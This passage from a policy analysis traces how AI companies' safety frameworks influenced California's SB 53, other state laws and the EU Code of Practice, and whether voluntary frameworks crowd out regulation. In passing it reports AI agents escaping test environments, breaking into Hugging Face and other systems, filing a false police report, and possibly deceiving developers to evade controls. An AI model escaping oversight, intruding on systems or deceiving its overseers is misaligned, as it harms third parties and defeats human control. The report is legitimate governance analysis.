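| Response to critical incidents | Anthropic and OpenAI, as internal procedures or drills | Little |
| Internal governance | All twelve, as accountability | Seoul |
| Risks from internal use | A few, including OpenAI's | Seoul, as risk across a model's life |

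The White House commitments included protection for model weights and testing by outsiders two months before Anthropic published the first framework, so California could have borrowed both without any framework. The size test came from the executive order, which required developers who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their safety tests to the federal government. The order also named dangers close to those on California's list: novices making weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and models that evade human control through deception. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then its threshold had become a common reference point.

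The companies themselves contributed the idea of a public document that links capability thresholds to safeguards. Neither the White House commitments nor the executive order included this link. The Seoul commitments did, but they came eight months after METR's proposal and Anthropic's policy, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both already using frameworks. The Seoul commitments therefore seem to have introduced governments to the companies' idea, rather than being an independent source of it.

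California copied this idea in a weaker form. Most company frameworks, like the Seoul commitments, described circumstances in which the developer would stop. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds, its safeguards and how it reviews them before release, but it does not require the developer to set any conditions for stopping.

The duties outside the framework have other origins. The release report resembles the system cards that developers already published, and the act accepts a system card in its place. Whistleblower protection extends existing state labour law, although in 2024 Anthropic had promised its staff an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its policy. No company could have set up compulsory incident reports to the state, or penalties for misleading statements, by itself.

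### What the drafting record shows

When Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, added the framework requirements in July 2025, his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, stated that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" and linked to the Seoul text. In the act itself, the legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of writing, using and publishing such frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public.

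These statements are good evidence that the frameworks influenced the law, but weaker evidence that the law needed them. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, so Wiener had reason to present the next one as a modest step that companies had already taken. Wiener also credited the expert group that Newsom had convened after the veto, and he added the new requirements three weeks after the group published the California Report.

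The name of the required document changed during drafting. In July Wiener called it a safety and security protocol, the term in several state bills. By September the bill called it a "frontier AI framework", the title of the document Meta had published in February. The drafters may have taken the name from the companies, but they had already decided to require such a document.

The amendments are a better test of whether requirements pass more easily when companies already meet them. *SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) lists the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, dropped a requirement for independent audits, and moved assessments of internal use from public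 documents to confidential summaries. They also limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. They kept the duty to write, publish and follow a framework. Large developers were already publishing frameworks, so this is roughly what Karnofsky and Wildeford would predict.

The bill still met industry resistance. The committee recorded support from only one developer, Anthropic. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it. That last group represents Amazon, Google and Meta, which had all published frameworks. A company may follow a practice voluntarily but object to a law that lets the state fine it for doing so poorly. Some of these groups may have softened their positions after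 the final amendments, which appeared days before the hearing.

### The parallel-development explanation

CSIS offers another explanation for why laws and company frameworks resemble each other. It compared six American state bills with the Seoul commitments, the EU's Code of Practice and Anthropic's proposal for legislation. All nine required a published safety framework, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risk. In CSIS's view, the documents developed side by side between the autumn of 2023 and 2025 because many of the same people worked on them, and no single text was the original.

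The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a group that helped write the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and co-author of the California Report, was vice-chair of another of the code's groups. State lawmakers coordinated their bills. The same campaign groups, some with money from the same philanthropists, took part in Europe and America, and the same few companies lobbied in both places. People have continued to move between these institutions. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of three leaders of Newsom's expert group, has since joined Anthropic.

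If CSIS is right, the frameworks deserve less credit, since the people who promoted them could have taken the same ideas directly to legislators. But the frameworks still had a role, because once Anthropic had published a policy, with advice from METR's staff, officials could point to a working document when they asked other companies for promises at Seoul. A shared network of experts explains why several governments considered the same idea at about the same time, but it doesn't explain why they thought companies could carry it out.

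CSIS calls Executive Order 14110 the first internationally influential document on governing frontier AI. The order came about six weeks after Anthropic's policy took effect, too soon for the policy to have shaped much of it. It set out how to identify the most powerful models and required companies to report on them, but it did not require companies to write frameworks. The timing suggests that SB 53's size test and reporting duty came mostly from government, while its requirement for a published framework with thresholds came mostly from METR and the companies.

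Anthropic also appealed to legislators more directly, with a legislative proposal that recommended disclosure rules for the largest developers. CSIS describes the proposal as explicitly intended to inform the debates on the state bills. A company can lobby for a law without having a framework, but it can support the law more comfortably if it already does most of what the law would require. This may be how Anthropic's policy helped most.

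California might well have passed something similar even if few companies had adopted voluntary frameworks. SB 1047 already required developers to write a safety plan when Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks at that point. The legislature passed that bill, but the governor signed only its successor, SB 53. By then twelve companies had frameworks, which made SB 53 easier to present as reasonable, though it was also much weaker than SB 1047. The frameworks clearly shaped what SB 53 requires, but it is much less certain whether they brought it forward by years, by months or not at all.

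### New York and Illinois follow

California's law gave other states a closer model than any company's document. The New York Senate approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before Wiener added framework rules to his own bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The bill changed considerably between those dates. According to CSIS, an earlier version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have barred developers from releasing those that posed too high a risk. The final version adopted California's tests of computing power and revenue and, like California's law, counts an incident as catastrophic if it harms more than 50 people. It also added loss of control to its list of dangers.

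New York kept some different rules. Developers there generally have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, but New York's act has no whistleblower protections. CSIS attributes the convergence to a "lock-in effect", in which the least controversial version to become law set the benchmark for the others. A Massachusetts bill, which had not passed by June 2026, also moved toward that benchmark.

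Illinois SB 315, which CSIS describes as recently approved in its analysis to June 2026, has the same structure and reporting deadlines as California's act but also requires developers to use third-party evaluators. The evaluators have their own duties under the act and can face penalties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits SB 53 with inspiring the frameworks in both New York and Illinois.

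If the company frameworks helped to produce California's law, other states copying that law would multiply the frameworks' effect. States that copy a law also copy its weaknesses, such as a narrow definition of catastrophe. Illinois is evidence that legislators can add to the text they borrow, and that a requirement can pass in one state after failing in another.

### A law without a minimum standard

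SB 53 can reduce risk only if it changes what developers do. The largest developers already had frameworks, so for them the act mainly makes it harder to abandon those frameworks, ignore them or mislead people about them.

The critics mainly complain that the act sets no minimum quality for a framework. The legislature's own committee also said that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. For example, a developer has to describe its approach to third-party assessment, but apparently could write that it uses none. Even a framework that scored 18 per cent, the median in Stelling and colleagues' assessment, could satisfy SB 53 if it addressed all ten subjects and the company followed it.

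The duty to comply may even discourage firm promises, because a developer that writes "we will pause" risks a penalty if it carries on, and can avoid that risk by writing "we may consider pausing" instead. Companies can also make their ambitious promises outside the framework that the law obliges them to follow. Anthropic, for example, addresses SB 53 in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking that policy might not count as breaking the framework. The ban on misleading statements still applies to its public statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

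Ziosi and her co-authors defend a light law on different grounds. They argue that acting early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices but makes them disclose evidence, which officials can check and use to write better rules later. On this view, the act should be judged by what the state learns from it. They concede that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

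### The first year

The public does not yet know how much California has learned from the reports. The act exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from the state's public records law, and the first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until January 2027.

The act defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that, according to a California emergency official, OpenAI did not have to report the break-in at Hugging Face. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which requires mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage. The break-in could still have counted if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. That wording is open to dispute, and the developer is usually the first to decide whether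 an event fits it. The broader categories in the earlier draft might have covered the break-in.

The first public accusation under the act came in February, a few weeks after it took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them.

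OpenAI replied that it had to add those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber ability with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not think they were ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release.

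The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Under the act, though, OpenAI could now face a penalty for departing from its own document, whereas a year earlier a critic could only have embarrassed the company for it. But an unclear promise is hard to enforce, and OpenAI wrote this one itself. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He summarized the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", describe it honestly and not violate it.

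### California sues OpenAI

California's largest case against a developer so far relies on laws older than SB 53. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites on its first page the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance (something that endangers or obstructs a whole community).

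The first page does not cite SB 53. The choice of laws makes sense because SB 53 provides only for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to stop testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. A breach of SB 53 could still matter indirectly, since California courts can treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

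The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that such tests were strictly controlled. It describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. It also accuses OpenAI of not following its own internal policies. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the company's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem "every major AI lab" has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

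If the state can prove its allegations, the suit will show that a company's safety promises can have legal force even without a law like SB 53. A company may have deceived customers if it told them it monitors its models closely but doesn't. The legal risk gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less.

The suit also suggests that SB 53 may be a poor source of information. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages that described only some of the incidents. A reporting system that covered near misses would have given the state much of this information without a legal fight.

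Four non-profit groups filed a separate suit on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents including a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. Private groups cannot sue for penalties under SB 53, so the non-profits too had to rely on another law.

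### Frameworks as evidence of negligence

People harmed by a model could also sue its developer for negligence. They would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Courts judge reasonable care partly by what other companies in the same business do. Wildeford argues that safety frameworks could therefore affect liability before any legislature acts. Once most developers test for a danger and guard against it, a developer that doesn't will find it harder to defend itself.

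Suppose a company releases a model that helps somebody write a destructive computer worm, while its main competitors all screen requests for such help. The victims could use the competitors' frameworks to show that screening was possible and normal, and the company's own framework to show that it knew about the danger. The California complaint makes a similar argument about knowledge. It notes that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

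A low industry standard could help the defence instead. If every developer has a vague framework and weak filters, a careless one can argue that it did what everybody did. American courts do not have to accept this argument. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs carried them. But to rule this way, a court must decide for itself what care is reasonable. That is harder for AI than for radios because experts still disagree about how well the available safeguards work.

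Negligence law is also a poor remedy for the largest disasters. A developer can pay only as much as it and its insurers have, and the prospect of damages does little to deter it from taking a risk that could bankrupt it many times over. Negligence law is better suited to smaller failures, such as intrusions into other companies' computers, where a victim can identify the developer and measure the loss.

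## What the EU Code of Practice took from company frameworks

Unlike negligence law, which takes effect after someone has been harmed, the EU's AI Act requires companies to manage the risks of their most capable models in advance. A Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes how they can do so. The Code's safety chapter resembles a company framework even more closely than SB 53 does. But it is harder to show that the frameworks mattered here, because European legislators had made risk assessment compulsory before drafting of the Code began.

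### Broad duties and one accepted way to meet them

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act does not specify what a good evaluation looks like or how much risk is too much.

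Companies can follow the EU Code of Practice or comply with the AI Act in another way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other companies will have. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* goes further and describes a "presumption of conformity", in which regulators assume that a company following the Code obeys the law. But Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), the nine independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter, wrote in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could still find a signatory in breach of the Act.

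### From framework to incident report

A signatory starts by writing a framework that must cover four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation on a large scale. For each risk, the company must define measurable "risk tiers", which work like capability thresholds. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model can already do. The company describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when its models will reach the next tier. It then gives an unredacted copy of the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

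Before releasing a model, the company identifies the risks, runs evaluations, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and compares the results with its tiers. It has to allow a safety margin, because better prompting might have drawn out more ability and users might get around the filters. If a model scores just below the tier at which it could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the company may have to treat it as if it had reached that tier. Anthropic voluntarily did much the same with Claude Opus 4. If the company judges a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

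Independent evaluators must also test the model, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the full text, lists two exceptions. A company can skip independent testing if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In the second case, it must count the missing tests as extra uncertainty.

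The company sets all this out in a Model Report, which it must normally submit to the AI Office by the day of release. The report must justify the decision to proceed and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did as well as its score. For its most capable models, a company generally has to update the report every six months.

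The deadline for a company's first report on a serious incident depends on the harm and runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. It is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California requires companies to publish their frameworks, but they have to send the state little more than summaries. The Code is therefore much better designed than California's law to inform officials, but it is less help to outside critics trying to hold a company to its promises.

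### Company frameworks and older risk standards

The drafters had two kinds of model to work from: company safety frameworks and international standards for managing risk. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and its partners, compares the two. It covers the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, and standards that include ISO 31000, which any organisation can use, and one for medical devices. For each stage of risk management, from assigning responsibility to choosing safeguards, it identifies what one kind of document has and the other lacks. The study does not compare the frameworks with the Code, but it observes that proposals such as the Code build indirectly on both frameworks and standards. Marta Ziosi knew the drafting first-hand, as a vice-chair of one of the groups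 that wrote the safety chapter.

The frameworks' distinctive contributions were capability thresholds, a list of dangers fixed in advance, and triggers for new tests. Some also had channels for reporting incidents or provided for outside assessment. The Code includes all of these. General risk standards rarely include outside assessment in the form of third-party model tests.

The frameworks were weaker on the basics. Companies often left unclear what they meant by risk, why they chose their thresholds, and how a test score translated into the likelihood and severity of harm. Most frameworks did not properly address whether the people responsible for safety would have enough staff and money. Standards cover these points well, and the Code has rules on nearly all of them. It requires companies to estimate probability and severity, justify their criteria, separate the people who manage risk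 from those who oversee them, and provide enough staff, money and computing power.

The next table compares the Code with the frameworks directly. The counts come from METR's comparison of twelve frameworks.

| Subject | Company frameworks in 2025 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Nine of twelve | Compulsory for the four named risks |
| Stopping | Nine gave conditions for halting deployment, eight for halting development | No development, release or use unless the company judges the risk acceptable |
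| Protection of model weights | Eleven of twelve | A list of measures, or equivalents |
| Outside testing | Often optional | Compulsory, with two exceptions |
| Incidents | Internal procedures at Anthropic and OpenAI | Reports to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days |
| Wider harms to society | Mostly outside their scope | Companies must consider them |

In the first three rows, the Code's drafters adopted the companies' own ideas and made them more demanding. AI Frontiers called the Code's framework similar to existing company policies, which is true of its form. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the chapter, as a minimum standard of practice, might shape what other countries expect of developers.

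The drafters raised the demands most where companies had failed to learn from one another. Stelling and colleagues had found most frameworks weak on executive oversight and internal audit. The surest way to satisfy the Code's rule on responsibilities is to have an executive who monitors risk, does not also run research or products, and is supported by internal auditors. Some companies already had part of this structure. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares eight developers' documents with the Code, notes that a committee of OpenAI's board can reverse management's decisions. It found no public framework for the three Chinese developers it covers.

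The Code's clearest addition is the wider societal risks. When a company lists the risks its model might pose, it must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, the environment, democratic processes and animal welfare. It does not have to treat each of these as a systemic risk, because the Act reserves that term for harms that are specific to the most advanced capabilities and have a significant impact on the European market. The Code therefore requires companies to consider these harms, but this may lead to little action.

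The Code has no relative-risk clause, but it does not clearly forbid one. Companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both signed while their frameworks allowed them to take rivals' models into account. Companies that reason this way now have to convince the AI Office. The Code itself makes one similar concession: it exempts a model from the security rules if anybody can download a more capable one.

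### What companies fought over

The drafters appointed by the Commission worked for about nine months and consulted hundreds of people from industry, universities and campaign groups. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists "industry best practice" and providers' experience among its sources, along with research, other EU codes and international approaches, which the Act required the drafters to take into account. This is direct evidence that company practice informed the text, though it does not show how much.

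Companies and their trade groups wanted a lighter code. In comments on the first draft, ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, asked for flexibility, protection of intellectual property and fewer burdens on small firms. The European think tank interface, which supported compulsory outside assessment, called it the most contentious measure of the process and said industry opposition grew after the third draft. The final code kept the measure, with its two exceptions.

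Other parts of the Code shrank during drafting. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the performance indicators that companies would have used to measure whether they were meeting each commitment. It had sixteen commitments on systemic risk, and the final chapter has ten. Drafters can merge commitments without losing their content, so the lower number does not prove that the rules became weaker. Outsiders cannot attribute most changes to a particular company, because the drafters described the feedback they received only in general terms. They acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, and the Code could not demand more than the AI Act allowed.

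The fight over outside evaluators is evidence against the idea that voluntary practice makes a law easy to pass. Several companies already used outside evaluators voluntarily, but the industry still resisted a rule requiring them.

### What the Code would have been without frameworks

Company safety frameworks came too late to influence the AI Act much. Negotiators settled its main terms in December 2023, the same month OpenAI published the second framework. The Act would therefore have required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks even if no company had written a framework.

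By the time drafting of the Code began in the autumn of 2024, five companies had published frameworks and sixteen had promised at Seoul to do so. Without these, the drafters would probably have relied more on general risk standards. The code would then likely have asked companies to estimate likelihood and severity, which is very hard for a disaster that has never happened, without tying safeguards to what a model can do. The drafters might instead have invented capability tiers themselves. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the chapter, points out that they included a co-founder of Britain's AI Security Institute and a researcher from the Centre for the Governance of AI, so they belonged to a circle of experts who already commonly held the idea.

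Company frameworks thus seem to have given the Code its central mechanism, but not to have caused the legal duty behind it. They probably also made the text more precise than experts could have made it in nine months starting from nothing. That is a smaller effect than causing a law, but a vague code would have left the AI Office with little to enforce.

Company practice will keep affecting what the law requires, because many of the Code's rules call for the "state of the art". The glossary defines best practice as what developers of these models accept as best, and the state of the art as something beyond it. If one company invents a better test, its rivals may therefore have to match it. A company might also keep such a test secret to avoid raising the standard it has to meet. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out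 that neither the Act nor the Code settles who decides what counts as state of the art.

The influence now also runs from regulation to company frameworks. METR (2025) published a model framework for companies to adapt and marked which passages came from the Code and which from SB 53. Future frameworks may resemble the law because they were based on it.

### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to meet the Act's rules on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

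Of the twelve companies with published frameworks, six signed the whole Code and xAI signed one chapter. Meta, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and G42 are not on the list of signatories, though some of them may not offer a model in Europe that the strictest rules cover. Having a framework was evidently not enough to make a company accept the Code. xAI's choice better fits the theory that frameworks make similar rules easier to accept, since the chapter it signed was the one closest to the framework it had already written.

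Mistral promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework but had still not done so by late 2025. By signing the Code, it committed to write one for any model with systemic risk and show it to the AI Office. The prospect of enforcement appears to have achieved something here that a voluntary promise had not.

### The first enforcement cases

Companies had to obey these rules from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, examine models, restrict or recall them, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, whereas the largest penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

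The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot escape. OpenAI and Anthropic had particular reason to expect this question because their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Euronews reporting recounted in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

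A legal power has an advantage over a voluntary arrangement, in which a company chooses what to disclose and can stop when it likes. The AI Office could review what it received and require more.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Officials wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. In November, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that campaign groups had been urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

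The AI Office may lack the staff to make good use of what it learns. When the Code appeared, its drafters urged the Commission to expand the Office's safety unit to 100 people, and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments in frontier AI.

A case against either company would also face a legal obstacle. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its developer puts it on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers a model that escapes from a test, and some lawyers think it does not. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around this by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

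The Code supports the Commission's position up to a point. It says companies should assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and its security rules call for isolated environments that keep a model from copying itself elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. But the Code is voluntary, so the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, and a promise in the Code cannot extend the Act to conduct that legislators left out. The exemption also matters less if a model was already on sale when it escaped, because it covers work done before release.

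If the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover the stage at which the summer's break-ins happened. Some company frameworks do, including OpenAI's, which helped slow the company's work on Astra in August.

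## Whether frameworks hold back stronger law

When a company policy covers something the law leaves out, legislators may feel less need to extend the law. Some readers of METR's first proposal worried about this in 2023. If frameworks do take the place of binding law, the harm could outweigh their other indirect effects, because only a law restrains developers that would rather take no precautions.

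The argument rests on three premises:

1. Once companies adopt frameworks, officials and the public feel that somebody is already handling the problem.
2. Companies and their trade associations cite their voluntary efforts when they oppose a binding rule.
3. Legislators therefore pass a weaker law than they otherwise would have, or pass it later.

It is easiest to check what companies cite, because their lobbyists put it in letters to legislators. But lobbyists include every argument they have, and legislators disregard many of them.

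Some critics instead complain that frameworks gave legislators a template with a low standard, which then persisted. On this view, voluntary action doesn't prevent a law and may even lead to one sooner, but legislators who might have gone further later copy that modest law or treat the matter as settled.

Two California bills help test these complaints. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a strict bill, after its opponents pointed to voluntary commitments. A year later he signed SB 53, which borrowed heavily from company practice. Other states then copied it.

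### Why companies restrain themselves

People who want a regulation have to organise, learn the subject and lobby, which takes time and money. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how companies can take advantage of this. If companies voluntarily give the public enough of what it wants, the remaining gain from a law will not be worth the campaign.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict law would be worth 10 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 4, for a net gain of 6. If companies voluntarily take measures worth 7, the law would add only 3, so nobody will spend 4 campaigning for it. The companies avoid the strict law and the public ends up with 7 instead of 6, so crowding out can leave both sides better off.

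For that to happen, the public must know what the voluntary measures are worth, and the companies must keep them up after the threat of a law fades. Both conditions are doubtful for AI. Outsiders struggle to judge how good a framework is, and companies can rewrite one at any time. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, at a time when it saw little federal interest in safety. It gave other reasons for the change, but a company expecting a strict law within months would have had more reason to keep the promise.

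Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, grew. This is evidence that companies restrain themselves to avoid regulation, but it does not show that a law would otherwise have passed.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents a later model in which self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. Its effects depend on whether a regulator is active. Without an active regulator, companies restrain themselves to prevent or end boycotts, which helps activists and hurts the companies. The US federal government has been close to that situation for most of the time since January 2025, when an administration opposed to AI regulation took office. Frameworks could hardly crowd out a federal law that nobody in power intended to pass, though they could still affect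 state law.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether insurers could police AI developers, and describes a harm that would develop slowly. If private regulation works well, the government may never build the expertise to regulate AI itself. But private and government regulation can also support each other, since private regulation tends to work better when companies expect the government to step in if it fails.

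### Experiments on pesticides and plastic bottles

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments to test whether voluntary action reassures three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined, but several important AI developers have no framework.

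Later experiments found much less of this effect. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two preregistered studies with more than 2,800 people, chosen to be representative of the US population. In one, they told some participants about Coca-Cola's pledges to reduce plastic waste and then asked about a law that would require deposits on bottles. The pledges improved people's opinion of the company's morality and credibility, but didn't significantly affect support for the law or make the company more persuasive when it took a position on the law.

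In their other study, Kim and colleagues tried to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm views on them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on that topic. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to reduce their use, with an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100, or a seventh of a standard deviation.

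The small overall change seems to have hidden two opposite reactions. People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think that the problem was already being fixed, a belief associated with less support for regulation. But these readers also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, which was associated with more support. A safety framework could easily produce both reactions, since it suggests that a developer is managing the danger and could accept a law.

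Kim and colleagues then repeated the earlier test in which a whole industry takes part. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had absorbed the information, support fell by less than 2 points, a result of borderline statistical significance.

These results make it unlikely that frameworks greatly reduce public demand for AI law. They are weaker evidence about officials, who write the laws but whom Kim and colleagues did not test. They also do not show whether voluntary efforts make a company more credible when it lobbies a regulator in private, or lead activists to campaign for better company policies instead of legislation.

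### Public opinion on AI companies

Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on AI, which would tell some people that developers have safety frameworks, tell others nothing, and ask both groups whether they want a law. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, came closest. They asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical sets of rules for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Some sets put governments in charge, and others put technology companies in charge.

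On average, Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents preferred government control to company control by about 3 percentage points, compared with a 12-point preference for safety over innovation. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese favoured government, Brazilians slightly favoured companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Such weak preferences might shift if companies seemed to be doing a good job, but Lundgren and Tallberg did not tell respondents what companies were already doing, so they did not test whether voluntary action reduces support for government control. They also found that people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs preferred government control more strongly than others did. Officials may be harder to reassure if they resemble that group.

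Frameworks might also affect public opinion by raising trust in the companies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses a 2023 American survey, links trust in government to more support for AI regulation and trust in AI itself to somewhat less. The link between trust in AI companies and support for regulation depended on whether the analysis controlled for how risky people thought AI was, so it's unclear whether trust in companies weakens demand for law.

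Polls give little sign that Americans feel reassured. In August 2023, a month before the first framework, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82 per cent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. In June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* found that 89 per cent of adults wanted companies to be required to disclose their safety tests. In the same survey, 43 per cent thought the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry mainly served the companies, and 9 per cent thought they mainly protected the public. Verasight surveyed 1,690 people, with a margin of error of 2.8 points.

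CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, asked more than once about a narrower measure, which would make companies tell the government on request how they trained AI that makes decisions. Support rose from 72 per cent in 2024 to 74 per cent in a later poll. Frameworks may have calmed some people while news about AI alarmed others, and polls cannot separate these effects. But legislators who held back after 2023 were not responding to a fall in public demand.

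### The fight over SB 1047

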